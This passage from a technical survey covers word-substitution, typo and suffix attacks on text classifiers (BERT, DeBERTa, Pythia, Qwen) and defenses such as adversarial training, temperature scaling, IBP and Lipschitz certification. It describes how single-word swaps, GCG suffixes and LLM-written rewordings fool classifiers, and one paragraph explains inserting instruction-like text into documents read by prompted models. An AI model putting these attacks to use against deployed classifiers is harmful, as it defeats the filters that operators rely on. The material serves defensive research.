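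The table gives accuracy under attack. Its first two rows come from Dong and colleagues, the next three from Li and colleagues, and the last from Raina and colleagues. "Same list" means the defender trained with the attacker's substitution set.

| Documents | Model | Attack | Undefended | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| IMDB | LSTM | Genetic, same list | 1.0% | 79.0% |
| IMDB | BERT | Genetic, same list | 16.4% | 70.2% |
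| IMDB | BERT | TextFooler, different list | 10.3% | 19.4% |
| AG News | BERT | TextFooler, same list | 19.1% | 39.0% |
| AG News | BERT | TextFooler, different list | 19.1% | 28.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeBERTa | TextFooler, default settings | 17.8% | 15.1% |

Only the two AG News rows isolate the effect of the list, because they differ in nothing else. ASCC scored about 11 points higher when the defender knew the attacker's list, and DNE about 16 points higher. Even this comparison may be slightly unfair to both methods, because Li and colleagues built the defender's separate list from word vectors without the adjustment that pushes antonyms apart, so the hulls may have contained antonyms.

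The gap between eleven points and sixty has several possible causes. The two BERT rows for IMDB differ by 51 points on the same kind of document, but the search method, the list and the training all differed too. Clean accuracy was 77.5% for Dong and colleagues' BERT and 87.8% for Li and colleagues', which suggests that the second model gave up less accuracy for robustness and gained less robustness. The Rotten Tomatoes test used another model and much shorter reviews. Its 15.1% result also varied by about two points between runs, and ASCC helped slightly there against other attacks, for example raising the figure from 20.4% to 23.5% under PWWS. No experiment has measured how much each cause contributes to the gap.

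The results between 15% and 39% are the better guide to the danger from a sender who isn't restricted to eight neighbours per word. They probably overstate that danger, because many of TextFooler's swaps change the meaning of the text.

### Softer labels and a higher temperature

Two cheaper methods do no search at all. They change only the way in which training scores the network's answers.

Label smoothing trains a classifier to make less certain predictions. With two labels and a smoothing coefficient of 0.2, the target for a positive review is 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", rather than the 1 and 0 used in ordinary training. Ordinary training keeps pushing the two logits apart because the model can never reach a target of 1. With a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the logits differ by $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and increases if the gap grows larger. A variant, adversarial label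 smoothing, uses the model's own predictions to decide which labels receive the probability taken from the correct one.

The other method divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Raina and colleagues proposed raising the temperature $T$ during training as a defense. At the usual temperature of 1, a gap of 4.6 between two logits gives a score of 0.99. At a temperature of 10, the same score requires a gap of 46, so training continues to separate the classes long after it would otherwise have had little effect.

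Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, argue that label smoothing and a higher training temperature both help by reducing overconfidence. The arithmetic supports this explanation better for label smoothing than for temperature. If the classifier returns to a temperature of 1 after training, a logit gap of 23 is enough to put its score within one part in ten billion of certainty. An attack that relies on drops in the score may then fail only because the drops are too small to detect. Raina and colleagues showed that such extreme scores can make a fragile model look robust, but they also report that a higher training temperature brings genuine robustness.

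Wang and Lin call the method TTSO and add a variant, TTSO++, which sets the temperature separately for each document:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the network's scores. At one point they describe uncertain documents as getting a lower temperature, but in the formula they get a higher one. With two labels the entropy is at most 0.69, so $T$ never leaves the range from 10 to 10.35. TTSO++ nevertheless beat TTSO in all 24 of their main comparisons, usually by one to three points, which is surprising for so small an adjustment.

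### The benchmark of Wang and Lin

Wang and Lin's January 2025 comparison is broader than that of Li and colleagues. It covers six datasets, including film reviews, paraphrase detection and commonsense questions, and uses the full test sets, whereas most earlier work used samples. The models are BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the newer BGE-M3. Wang and Lin excluded defenses that need a list of synonyms, such as ASCC and DNE, on the grounds that a defender can't know the attacker's list.

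The table shows results for BERT on SST-2, a set of one-sentence film reviews with 1,821 test examples. The last column gives RoBERTa's training time on the same data, as a multiple of its ordinary training time.

| Defense | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% | 1 |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% | 2.6 |
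| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% | 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% | 1.1 |

Under TextFooler, the undefended BERT labels 120 of the 1,821 sentences correctly. PGD raises that to 159 but takes six times as long to train. This is roughly as expected, since PGD takes five search steps before each training step. The increase in training time ranges from 4.1 times on one set of commonsense questions to 10.2 times on paraphrase detection. On another set of film reviews, however, PGD lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 5.35%.

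However, these settings may understate how well PGD and FreeLB can work. By the formula given earlier, $\delta$ starts at no more than 0.05, so after five steps of 0.03 it can reach at most 0.20, although the permitted radius was 1. Li and colleagues got their best results with 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, but more steps would make training even slower.

Label smoothing adds almost no overhead and does better than all three vector methods in this table. TTSO++ does far better than every other method, with 788 sentences still classified correctly. But Wang and Lin ran both attacks at their default settings, which do nothing to counter extreme scores. The 43.27% is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy. For the temperature methods, the true figure may be well below that limit, because an attacker who knew of the defense would begin by rescaling the scores.

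Outdated attacks are a wider problem with these tests. Wang and Lin point out that the standard software library they used contains no attacks developed after 2020. In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues still used three attacks from 2018 to 2020 to compare their new defense with ASCC and others, on 1,000 test documents per collection.

### Attacks that change one word

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that many successful examples from existing attacks changed only one word. On short film reviews, single-word changes made up 49% of TextFooler's successes and 66% of the successes of another attack, CLARE. The same words also recurred across examples. For instance, adding "online" to business stories repeatedly made the classifier label them as technology stories.

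Xu and colleagues, a group led from MIT, measure this with two numbers. The flip capability $\kappa(w)$ of a word $w$ is the share of correctly labelled sentences in which $w$, put in place of some other word, changes the label. The robustness $\rho$ of the classifier is one minus the average flip capability over the vocabulary $V$:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w).$$

Because $\rho$ is based on an average over words, it can be high even when a few words are dangerous. With a vocabulary of four words whose capabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.8, but an attacker needs only the first word. For BERT on AG News, $\rho$ was 90.9%, yet each of the most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30 in all, could flip at least 38.7% of the sentences. Measuring this by trying every word in every position took 197 hours on a graphics processor, so Xu and colleagues also devised a faster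 estimate that uses gradients to decide which swaps to try first.

Flip capability doesn't account for meaning, so Xu and colleagues' attack, SP-Attack, checks meaning afterwards. It tries the 50 words with the highest flip capability in every position of a sentence, and from the versions that change the label it picks one that is fluent and close to the original. It succeeded on 82.7% of the AG News items that BERT had labelled correctly and on 93.5% of the film reviews. The similarity threshold of 0.8 was lenient, since texts containing several random words can pass it. Human judges gave more informative results, finding that 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label. The attacker needs the classifier's gradients to calculate flip capability, but Xu and colleagues imagine an insider leaking the list of powerful words to outsiders, who can then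 use it without any access of their own.

SP-Defense trains on single-word changes. For half of each training batch it uses the gradient to find, in one backward pass, the swap that looks most harmful:

$$\ln p_y(\text{after the swap}) \approx \ln p_y(x) + \nabla_{v(x_i)}\ln p_y(x)\cdot\big(v(w)-v(x_i)\big).$$

This is a linear estimate of the effect of replacing word $x_i$ with word $w$, and evaluating it for the whole vocabulary takes very little compute. The other half of the batch mixes unaltered sentences, random swaps, and swaps that insert words typical of a different category. The method trains on real words throughout, unlike PGD.

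These are SP-Attack's success rates against BERT, as shares of the texts that the model labels correctly when unaltered. A2T is an earlier adversarial training method that also uses gradients to choose word swaps.

| Training | AG News | Film reviews (MR) | SST-2 | Hate speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 93.5% | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| Random swaps | 66.2% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
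| A2T | 62.7% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 87.3% |
| SP-Defense | 33.7% | 61.8% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

Compared with ordinary training, SP-Defense lowered SP-Attack's success rate by an average of 30.4 points for BERT and 21.2 points for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, although it made no difference for DistilBERT on the MR film reviews. Accuracy on clean text changed by little more than a point in either direction. Combining clean accuracy with the attack's success rate for BERT on AG News gives an accuracy under SP-Attack of about 16% before the defense and 63% after it. The training also lowered the success of TextFooler and two other attacks in 20 of 24 tests, so some of the benefit extends to attacks that change several words.

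SP-Defense gets by far its best result on AG News, where changing a single word still defeats the classifier in 33.7% of texts, compared with more than 60% in the other three collections. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), a university news article, contrasts the 33.7% with 66% for competing methods. The 66% is the rate after training with random swaps, and according to the article, the improvement in other applications was as small as two points.

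### Large language models as classifiers

All the models so far are small by current standards. A large language model might be harder to fool, since it handles synonyms well in conversation.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs a score per label and trained it on tasks such as spam detection and IMDB reviews. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a document. The added text is usually gibberish that a person reading the document would notice, so the attack is a different threat from a careful change of wording.

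Larger models were harder to attack on only some tasks. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the task of identifying the longer of two words. It generally made less difference among the Qwen2.5 models.

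Adversarial training helped much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of that pool and clean documents. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds lowered it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean documents usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round required so much more computation that they used more in total.

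These results look far better than those for PGD in Wang and Lin's benchmark, probably because Howe and colleagues trained on real attacked text and then tested with the same attack. The protection also carried over to a weaker attack called BEAST. When the extra tokens appeared nine tenths of the way through the document, larger models kept most of the protection and small models kept less. No model kept much when the tokens came at the beginning, which suggests that a model trained to disregard odd text at the end may still be vulnerable to it at the start.

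Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing attackers and defenders need. For a model of a given size, if both sides double their computing, the attacker gains an advantage. Larger models shift the balance in the defender's favour, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computing than defending. This extrapolates from models far smaller than today's largest ones.

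Many people now skip the training and prompt a language model to label a document. Wang and Lin left such models out because the two they tried, with 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, had lower clean accuracy than BERT and its relatives. Their judgement applies only to small models from 2024. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked language models that worked from a prompt alone. They had other language models write the altered texts and adapt them to the target's responses. The altered texts read naturally, stayed close to the original meaning, and often fooled models that the attacker had never queried. That matters for the depot message, whose sender can't query the analyst's system but has unlimited use of a similar one.

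Attacks on sentiment classifiers now also need fewer queries. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) prepare a dictionary of harmful swaps from earlier data and apply it to new texts. Their attack succeeds 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries, over 30% fewer than its closest competitor. This makes the attack harder to detect by watching for bursts of similar queries. Enhos and colleagues also built a defense on the same idea.

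A prompted model receives the user's instructions and the document as a single stream of text, so the document's author can insert passages that the model may treat as instructions, possibly where no human reader would look. A classifier with a fixed set of label scores does not have this weakness. The inserted text does not change the document's real content, and therefore its correct label stays the same. Training on synonyms does not address the problem because the author adds text instead of replacing words.

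## Proving a prediction safe with interval bounds

The defender can check all 24 permitted wordings of the depot message one by one. A film review has far too many wordings to check individually, so a proof has to cover them all in one calculation.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) proves a prediction safe by computing the lowest and highest possible value of every number in the network, one layer at a time. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted rewording can change the prediction. The technique came from work on images, and two groups applied it to text in 2019. Jia and colleagues used it for word swaps. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) covered both word swaps and typos.

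### The box and the rules

The calculation starts from the word vectors. Let $S(x,i)$ be the substitution set of the word at position $i$, including the word itself, and let $\phi(w)_j$ be the $j$-th number in the vector of word $w$. Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest value of each number over the set:

$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,\qquad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j .$$

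These limits define an axis-aligned box that contains every substitute's vector. The box also contains many points that aren't any word's vector, and the proof has to cover those too.

Each later layer takes intervals in and gives intervals out, and each kind of operation has its own rule. A linear layer computes $a^\top x+b$ with fixed weights $a$. Its result is largest when every positive weight meets the top of its interval and every negative weight meets the bottom. In terms of the middle and half-width of the intervals,

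$$\mu=\tfrac12 a^\top(\ell+u)+b,\qquad r=\tfrac12|a|^\top(u-\ell),$$

and the result lies between $\mu-r$ and $\mu+r$.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Since its output never falls when its input rises, applying it to the ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval. The same holds for the other common activation functions.

LSTMs and attention layers also multiply pairs of numbers that can both vary. The smallest and largest possible products occur at the ends of the two intervals, so the bounds are the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8.

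The softmax weight of item $c$ is highest when its own raw score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

$$u^{\text{softmax}}_c=\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c}+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{\ell_j}} .$$

Swapping $u$ and $\ell$ gives the lower limit.

No rule leaves out a value that the network could produce, so the final intervals are valid for every permitted rewording. But they may be so wide that the test on the final scores fails even though the prediction is safe.

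### A worked example

Suppose a message has only two words, "shipment depot", and the sender may replace "shipment" with "delivery" and "depot" with "warehouse". The invented vectors are (1.0, 0.2) for "shipment", (0.8, 0.4) for "delivery", (0.6, 0.6) for "depot" and (0.2, −0.2) for "warehouse". The network averages the two vectors, applies ReLU to get $h_1$ and $h_2$, and computes the score $2h_1-h_2-b$. A positive score means "relevant".

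| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---:|---:|
| "shipment" or "delivery" | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| "depot" or "warehouse" | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.0 to 0.5 |
| After ReLU | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.0 to 0.5 |

The score is lowest when $h_1$ is at its minimum and $h_2$ at its maximum, which gives $2(0.5)-0.5-b=0.5-b$. If $b$ is 0.3, the score can't fall below 0.2, so the label "relevant" is certified.

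With only four possible messages, the true minimum is easy to check.

| Message | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score if $b=0.3$ | Score if $b=0.6$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| shipment depot | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| shipment warehouse | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| delivery depot | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| delivery warehouse | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

For $b=0.3$, the true minimum is 0.6 and the IBP bound is 0.2. For $b=0.6$, the true minimum is 0.3 but the bound drops to −0.1, so IBP can't prove that all four messages get the right label, even though they do.

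The gap arises because the bound combines $h_1=0.5$, which requires "warehouse", with $h_2=0.5$, which requires "depot", and no message contains both words in the same position. IBP does not track that the two values come from the same word, and it loses a little more of this information at every layer.

### Training for tight bounds

Because such losses add up, IBP proves almost nothing about a normally trained network. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to have good bounds. They run the intervals through to the loss, obtain an upper limit $u^{\text{loss}}$ on the loss under any permitted rewording, and minimise

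$$(1-\kappa)\,L(x,y;\theta)+\kappa\,u^{\text{loss}}(x,y;\theta).$$

The setting $\kappa$ is the weight given to the bound in the training loss, and its final value was 0.8 for IMDB. In the example with $b=0.6$, the original message has a score of 0.6 and a loss of 0.44. The worst score the bound allows is −0.1, with a loss of 0.74, so the training loss is $0.2\times0.44+0.8\times0.74\approx0.68$. The IBP term can overestimate the worst loss but never underestimate it, unlike adversarial training, which uses only the worst rewording its search finds.

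Starting with the full box makes training difficult, since at first the bounds are so loose that they give little guidance. Jia and colleagues shrink each box towards the original word by a factor $\epsilon$,

$$\ell_{ij}\leftarrow\phi(x_i)_j-\epsilon\,\big(\phi(x_i)_j-\ell_{ij}\big),\qquad u_{ij}\leftarrow\phi(x_i)_j+\epsilon\,\big(u_{ij}-\phi(x_i)_j\big),$$

and raise $\epsilon$ steadily from 0 to 1. For "shipment depot" with $b=0.6$, the lower bound on the score is 0.6 at $\epsilon=0$, 0.25 at $\epsilon=0.5$ and −0.1 at $\epsilon=1$. Using the full box from the start cost the convolutional network (CNN) about 5 points of certified accuracy, and cost a simpler network that averages word vectors about 22. Raising $\kappa$ gradually turned out to be unnecessary.

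The word vectors matter just as much, because a box fits some arrangements of points tightly and others badly. Jia and colleagues therefore put a trainable layer between the standard vectors and the network, and draw the box around that layer's output. Without this layer, or with the box drawn around its input instead, the CNN never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set.

Jia and colleagues also delete all words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary used to build the substitution sets before the network processes the text. The attacker can't replace those words, so training for certified accuracy would otherwise strongly push the network to base its predictions on them. That would raise the certified figure without making the classifier any safer against a real sender.

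### What the proofs cover on film reviews

Here are the results for three kinds of network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The last column gives accuracy under the genetic attack.

| Network | Training | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Averaged word vectors | Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| Averaged word vectors | IBP | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| CNN | Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| CNN | Random rewordings added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
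| CNN | IBP | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| LSTM | IBP | 63.0% | 64.7% |

For all three IBP-trained networks, the two limits are less than two points apart, so a better attack could find few additional errors. Certifying the CNN on all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours. However, IBP training takes two to four times as long as usual for each pass through the data.

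IBP training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy by eight points. The network reached only 86% on its own training reviews, so it is underfitting rather than overfitting. Making it deeper or wider didn't help.

The remaining errors are fairly benign. In the cases where the attack succeeded, the IBP-trained CNN had been more than 70% confident in the correct label only 14% of the time, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN. The attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. An analyst with time to open some rejected messages could start with the low-confidence ones.

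Some defenses without proofs have higher measured accuracy under attack than IBP training. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, train word vectors so that each word lies close to its synonyms and far from randomly chosen words. Their CNN had 88.1% clean accuracy on IMDB and at least 81.1% under each of four attacks. The IBP-trained CNN in the same test had 81.7% clean accuracy and between 75.9% and 76.6% under attack. The results on typos show why one shouldn't assume that these four attacks are the worst possible. If they were, the proof would not be worth the loss in accuracy.

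### Typos, and an attack that missed most of the errors

Huang and colleagues studied an attacker who may hit a neighbouring key on an American keyboard up to three times in a one-sentence film review. A box fits this threat poorly. It lets every character vary at once, so it also covers reviews with a typo in every position.

They use a different shape, built from single changes. Let $x_0$ be the vectors of the original text and $p_m$ the vectors after the $m$-th possible single typo. A text with $\delta$ typos in different positions has vectors

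$$x_0+\sum_{m=1}^{\delta}(p_m-x_0)=\frac1\delta\sum_{m=1}^{\delta}\big[x_0+\delta\,(p_m-x_0)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average of points, each a single typo stretched by a factor of $\delta$, so every text with up to $\delta$ typos lies in the convex hull of the original and these stretched typos. The method runs the corner points through the first layer, takes the lowest and highest value of each output, and continues with ordinary IBP.

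In the two-word example with $b=0.6$, suppose the sender may change only one of the words. The corner points then give $h_1$ between 0.6 and 0.8 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at least 0.1 and the label is certified. If both words may change, stretching the shape by two gives a lower bound of −0.4, which is worse than the −0.1 from the box. The shape gives a tighter bound than the box only when the attacker may change a small part of the text.

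Three typos can turn a single sentence into as many as 1,436,026 variants. Huang and colleagues ran the classifier on all the variants, so this is one of the few cases where robust accuracy is known exactly. The adversarial training used HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to change.

| Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
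| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

When robustness is measured only with the HotFlip attack, adversarial training beats IBP on both clean and attacked text. But for about half of all test sentences, HotFlip fails to change the predicted label while some other combination of typos succeeds. For example, the prediction for "you've seen them a million times" flips from negative to positive when "seen" becomes "sern".

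The difference is much smaller in the other two experiments. For synonym swaps in film reviews, where no sentence had more than 5,136 variants, adversarial training gave 76.8% accuracy under HotFlip and 74.6% robust accuracy. IBP gave 76.5% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who doesn't need the guarantee. For up to two typos in news items, robust accuracy was 81.6% with adversarial training and 87.1% with IBP.

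Word vectors that place synonyms close together also help with verification, because they shrink the region the proof must cover. With these vectors, the share of sentences IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%, even for a normally trained network.

### Why the bounds fail in deep transformers

All of these networks have only a few layers. The following example shows what happens with more. Suppose a layer turns two numbers $a$ and $b$ into

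$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

A second layer of the same kind turns them back into $a$ and $b$, so if both start between −1 and 1, they are still between −1 and 1 after 24 such layers. IBP treats the two inputs as unrelated, so it widens the interval by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at every layer and gives −4,096 to 4,096 after 24 layers.

The standard version of BERT has 12 transformer layers, each with several linear steps, and self-attention loosens IBP's bounds further. The layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each word, then multiplies queries by keys to set how much each word draws on the others. Both come from the same uncertain words, but IBP's rule for products ignores this connection. If a query and a key are the same number between −1 and 1, their product can't be negative, yet the rule gives a range of −1 to 1. The softmax rule also ignores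 that attention weights sum to one. With two raw scores between −1 and 1, it allows both weights to be 0.88 at once.

IBP can work on networks that use attention. Jia and colleagues trained a small attention network to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and certified 72.4% of the test pairs when the attacker could reword only the second sentence. But Yang and colleagues left IBP out of their comparison for networks like BERT because its bounds are too loose.

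*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method designed for Transformers. It bounds each number in the network above and below by a linear function instead of a constant, so the bounds for later layers can account for two numbers depending on the same inputs. These bounds were significantly tighter than those of plain IBP and consistently reflected which words mattered to a sentence's sentiment.

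In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, which uses shapes called zonotopes. A zonotope writes every uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, known as noise symbols, each between −1 and 1. In the two-word example, the first word is $(0.9,0.3)+e_1(0.1,-0.1)$ and the second is $(0.4,0.2)+e_2(0.2,0.4)$. ReLU changes nothing here because neither average can be negative, so the score works out as

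$$2h_1-h_2-b=1.05+0.15\,e_1+0\,e_2-b .$$

The lower bound is $0.9-b$, which is the true minimum, so the label is also certified for $b=0.6$. The method accounts for "warehouse" lowering both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the two effects cancel.

The result is exact only because each word has one substitute and the network is linear over the whole range. In a real transformer, the method has to approximate every product and softmax with new noise symbols, whose number grows quickly. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes this line of work as merging noise symbols to save time and adding the constraint that softmax weights sum to one. The paper itself looks for the exact size of the smallest harmful change, while the other methods give only a lower bound.

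Verification of transformers often uses a different threat model from Jia and colleagues' lists. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (May 2026) tests whether the label stays the same when each altered word's vector moves by less than a distance $\epsilon$. Such a certificate covers a synonym only if its vector is closer than $\epsilon$ to the original word's. With the invented coordinates used earlier for "depot", "warehouse" and "storehouse", $\epsilon$ would have to exceed 4.24 to cover both substitutes, and the proof would also have to hold at every other point in the circle of that radius. A certified distance is therefore hard to translate into a share of messages that are safe from rewording, because doing so requires checking, word by word, which substitutes fall within that distance.

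### Proofs for insertions and deletions

IBP requires a fixed number of inputs. Inserting or deleting a character changes that number and shifts everything after it, so the boxes no longer line up. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) limits how fast the score can change instead of using boxes.

Their method, LipsLev, uses a Lipschitz constant, which is a number $G$ such that changing the input by a distance $d$ can never change the output by more than $G\,d$. Here the distance is the edit distance in characters. Let $g(x)$ be the margin, meaning the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival. Each edit can lower the margin by at most $G$, so the label is safe for at least

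$$\left\lfloor\frac{g(x)}{G}\right\rfloor$$

edits, taking the smallest such number over all rival labels. This is the certified radius. With a margin of 2.4 and a constant of 1, it is two edits.

One finds $G$ by computing a constant for each layer and multiplying the constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), explains that this works because if one function stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The true figure may be far lower, because the two layers may not stretch the same input most. The bound can therefore become looser with each added layer, as in IBP.

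Edit distance makes sense for characters but not for the vectors inside a network. Between layers, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a version in which replacing one vector by another costs the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. For a convolutional network with $n$ convolutional layers, the constant is

$$G=\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_y\rVert\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{n}M(K^{(i)})\cdot M(E).$$

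The first factor is the difference between the final weights of the two labels. Each $M(K^{(i)})$ is the sum of the sizes of one layer's filters, and $M(E)$ is the largest change one edit can cause in the character vectors. During training, the method divides each layer by its own constant, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. Certifying a document then takes a single run of the network.

The table shows the model with the highest clean accuracy for each collection. The single-edit values in the exact column come from trying every possible edit.

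| Documents | Clean | Exact, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 100.00% | 86.67% | 85.33% | 85.33% | 68.67% |

The Fake-News row uses only 50 articles, while the other rows use 1,000 documents each. On AG News, LipsLev proves 38.80% of items safe from one edit, but 62.07% are actually safe, so the 23-point gap comes from the looseness of the bound. On IMDB, LipsLev proves barely half as many items safe as IBP does.

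LipsLev's advantage is speed. It takes about a hundredth of a second per news item, while trying every edit takes 29 seconds. The IBP column comes from an adapted version of IBP that still has to run every edited text through the first layers, which makes it slower than classifying all those texts. Neither trying every edit nor the adapted IBP is practical for two edits.

For a short message, trying every edit is feasible. With an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, 2,730 other texts are one edit away from the depot message. Two edits give a few million texts, which makes a fast bound attractive, though not one that certifies only 13.93%.

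The constraint also sharply reduces clean accuracy. On SST-2, a network of the same design had 87.2% clean validation accuracy without the constraint and 66.6% with it. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 55.7%. Weaker penalties on the constant preserved more accuracy but gave almost no certificates.

The guarantee would cover a sender who writes "dep0t", but not one who writes "daybreak" for "dawn", a change of six edits. LipsLev also doesn't apply to transformers, because their tokenizers regroup characters after an edit and self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Self-attention lacks one because its output contains products of its inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe scaling any of these proofs to production models as an open challenge.

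### Growth bounds and two figures called certified

A related method limits the effect of each input number separately. A growth bound matrix (GBM), from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, holds for every output $i$ and input $j$ a number $M_{ij}$ that the slope of that output with respect to that input never exceeds. If a rewording changes the inputs by $\delta$, the output $F_i$ can fall by at most

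$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .$$

Training adds the sum of all the entries $M_{ij}$ to the loss, which pushes the network towards smaller slopes. An LSTM trained this way took 25 seconds per pass through the IMDB training data, compared with almost five minutes for IBP.

The inequality gives a weak proof because it ignores the direction of each change. In the two-word example, the slopes for each word's two numbers are at most 1 and 0.5. If both words change, the inequality limits the fall in the score to $0.2+0.1+0.4+0.4=1.1$, but the real fall is 0.3. With $b=0.3$, the original score is 0.9, which is less than 1.1, so this bound can't certify the label, although IBP easily can.

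S-GBT, which Bouri and colleagues published in June 2026, also limits how quickly the slopes themselves can change. If $T_{ijk}$ bounds the second derivatives, their limit on the fall is

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

For a given network, the new inequality can never certify a document that the old one does not, although they describe the resulting robustness guarantees as tighter. The first sum is exactly the GBM limit, which already holds for changes of any size, and the second sum can't be negative. A second-order term would help only if the first sum used the actual slopes at the original text instead of the largest slopes anywhere. Penalising curvature during training may still make a network harder to attack, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

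The 84.3% on IMDB that the GBM paper calls "certified" is accuracy under an attack, as is S-GBT's 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers. Both figures come from PSO, an attack that moves a swarm of candidate texts towards the most harmful ones found so far. S-GBT's figure also covers only documents that the network labelled correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 63.3%, so it labels 57.4% of all documents correctly under attack.

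The baselines in S-GBT's results table do not appear to have this restriction. The rows for ordinary training, IBP, ASCC and two other defenses are identical to those published in 2022 by Yang and colleagues, who attacked 1,000 documents drawn at random from the test set. The GBM row matches the GBM paper, which also describes a random sample and mentions no filter. The last column below gives all results on the same basis. ATFL is a form of adversarial training that uses a fast gradient-based search for word swaps.

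| Defense (CNN, Yahoo! Answers) | Clean | Reported under PSO | Share of all documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| IBP | 63.1% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| ASCC | 69.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| ATFL | 72.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |

S-GBT's reported lead of 23.4 points over GBM becomes a deficit of about 10 points after correction. The same correction puts S-GBT behind GBM in all twelve of the paper's comparisons, which cover two datasets, two kinds of network and three attacks. The gap is small on IMDB with an LSTM, for example 76.1% for S-GBT and 76.8% for GBM under PWWS.

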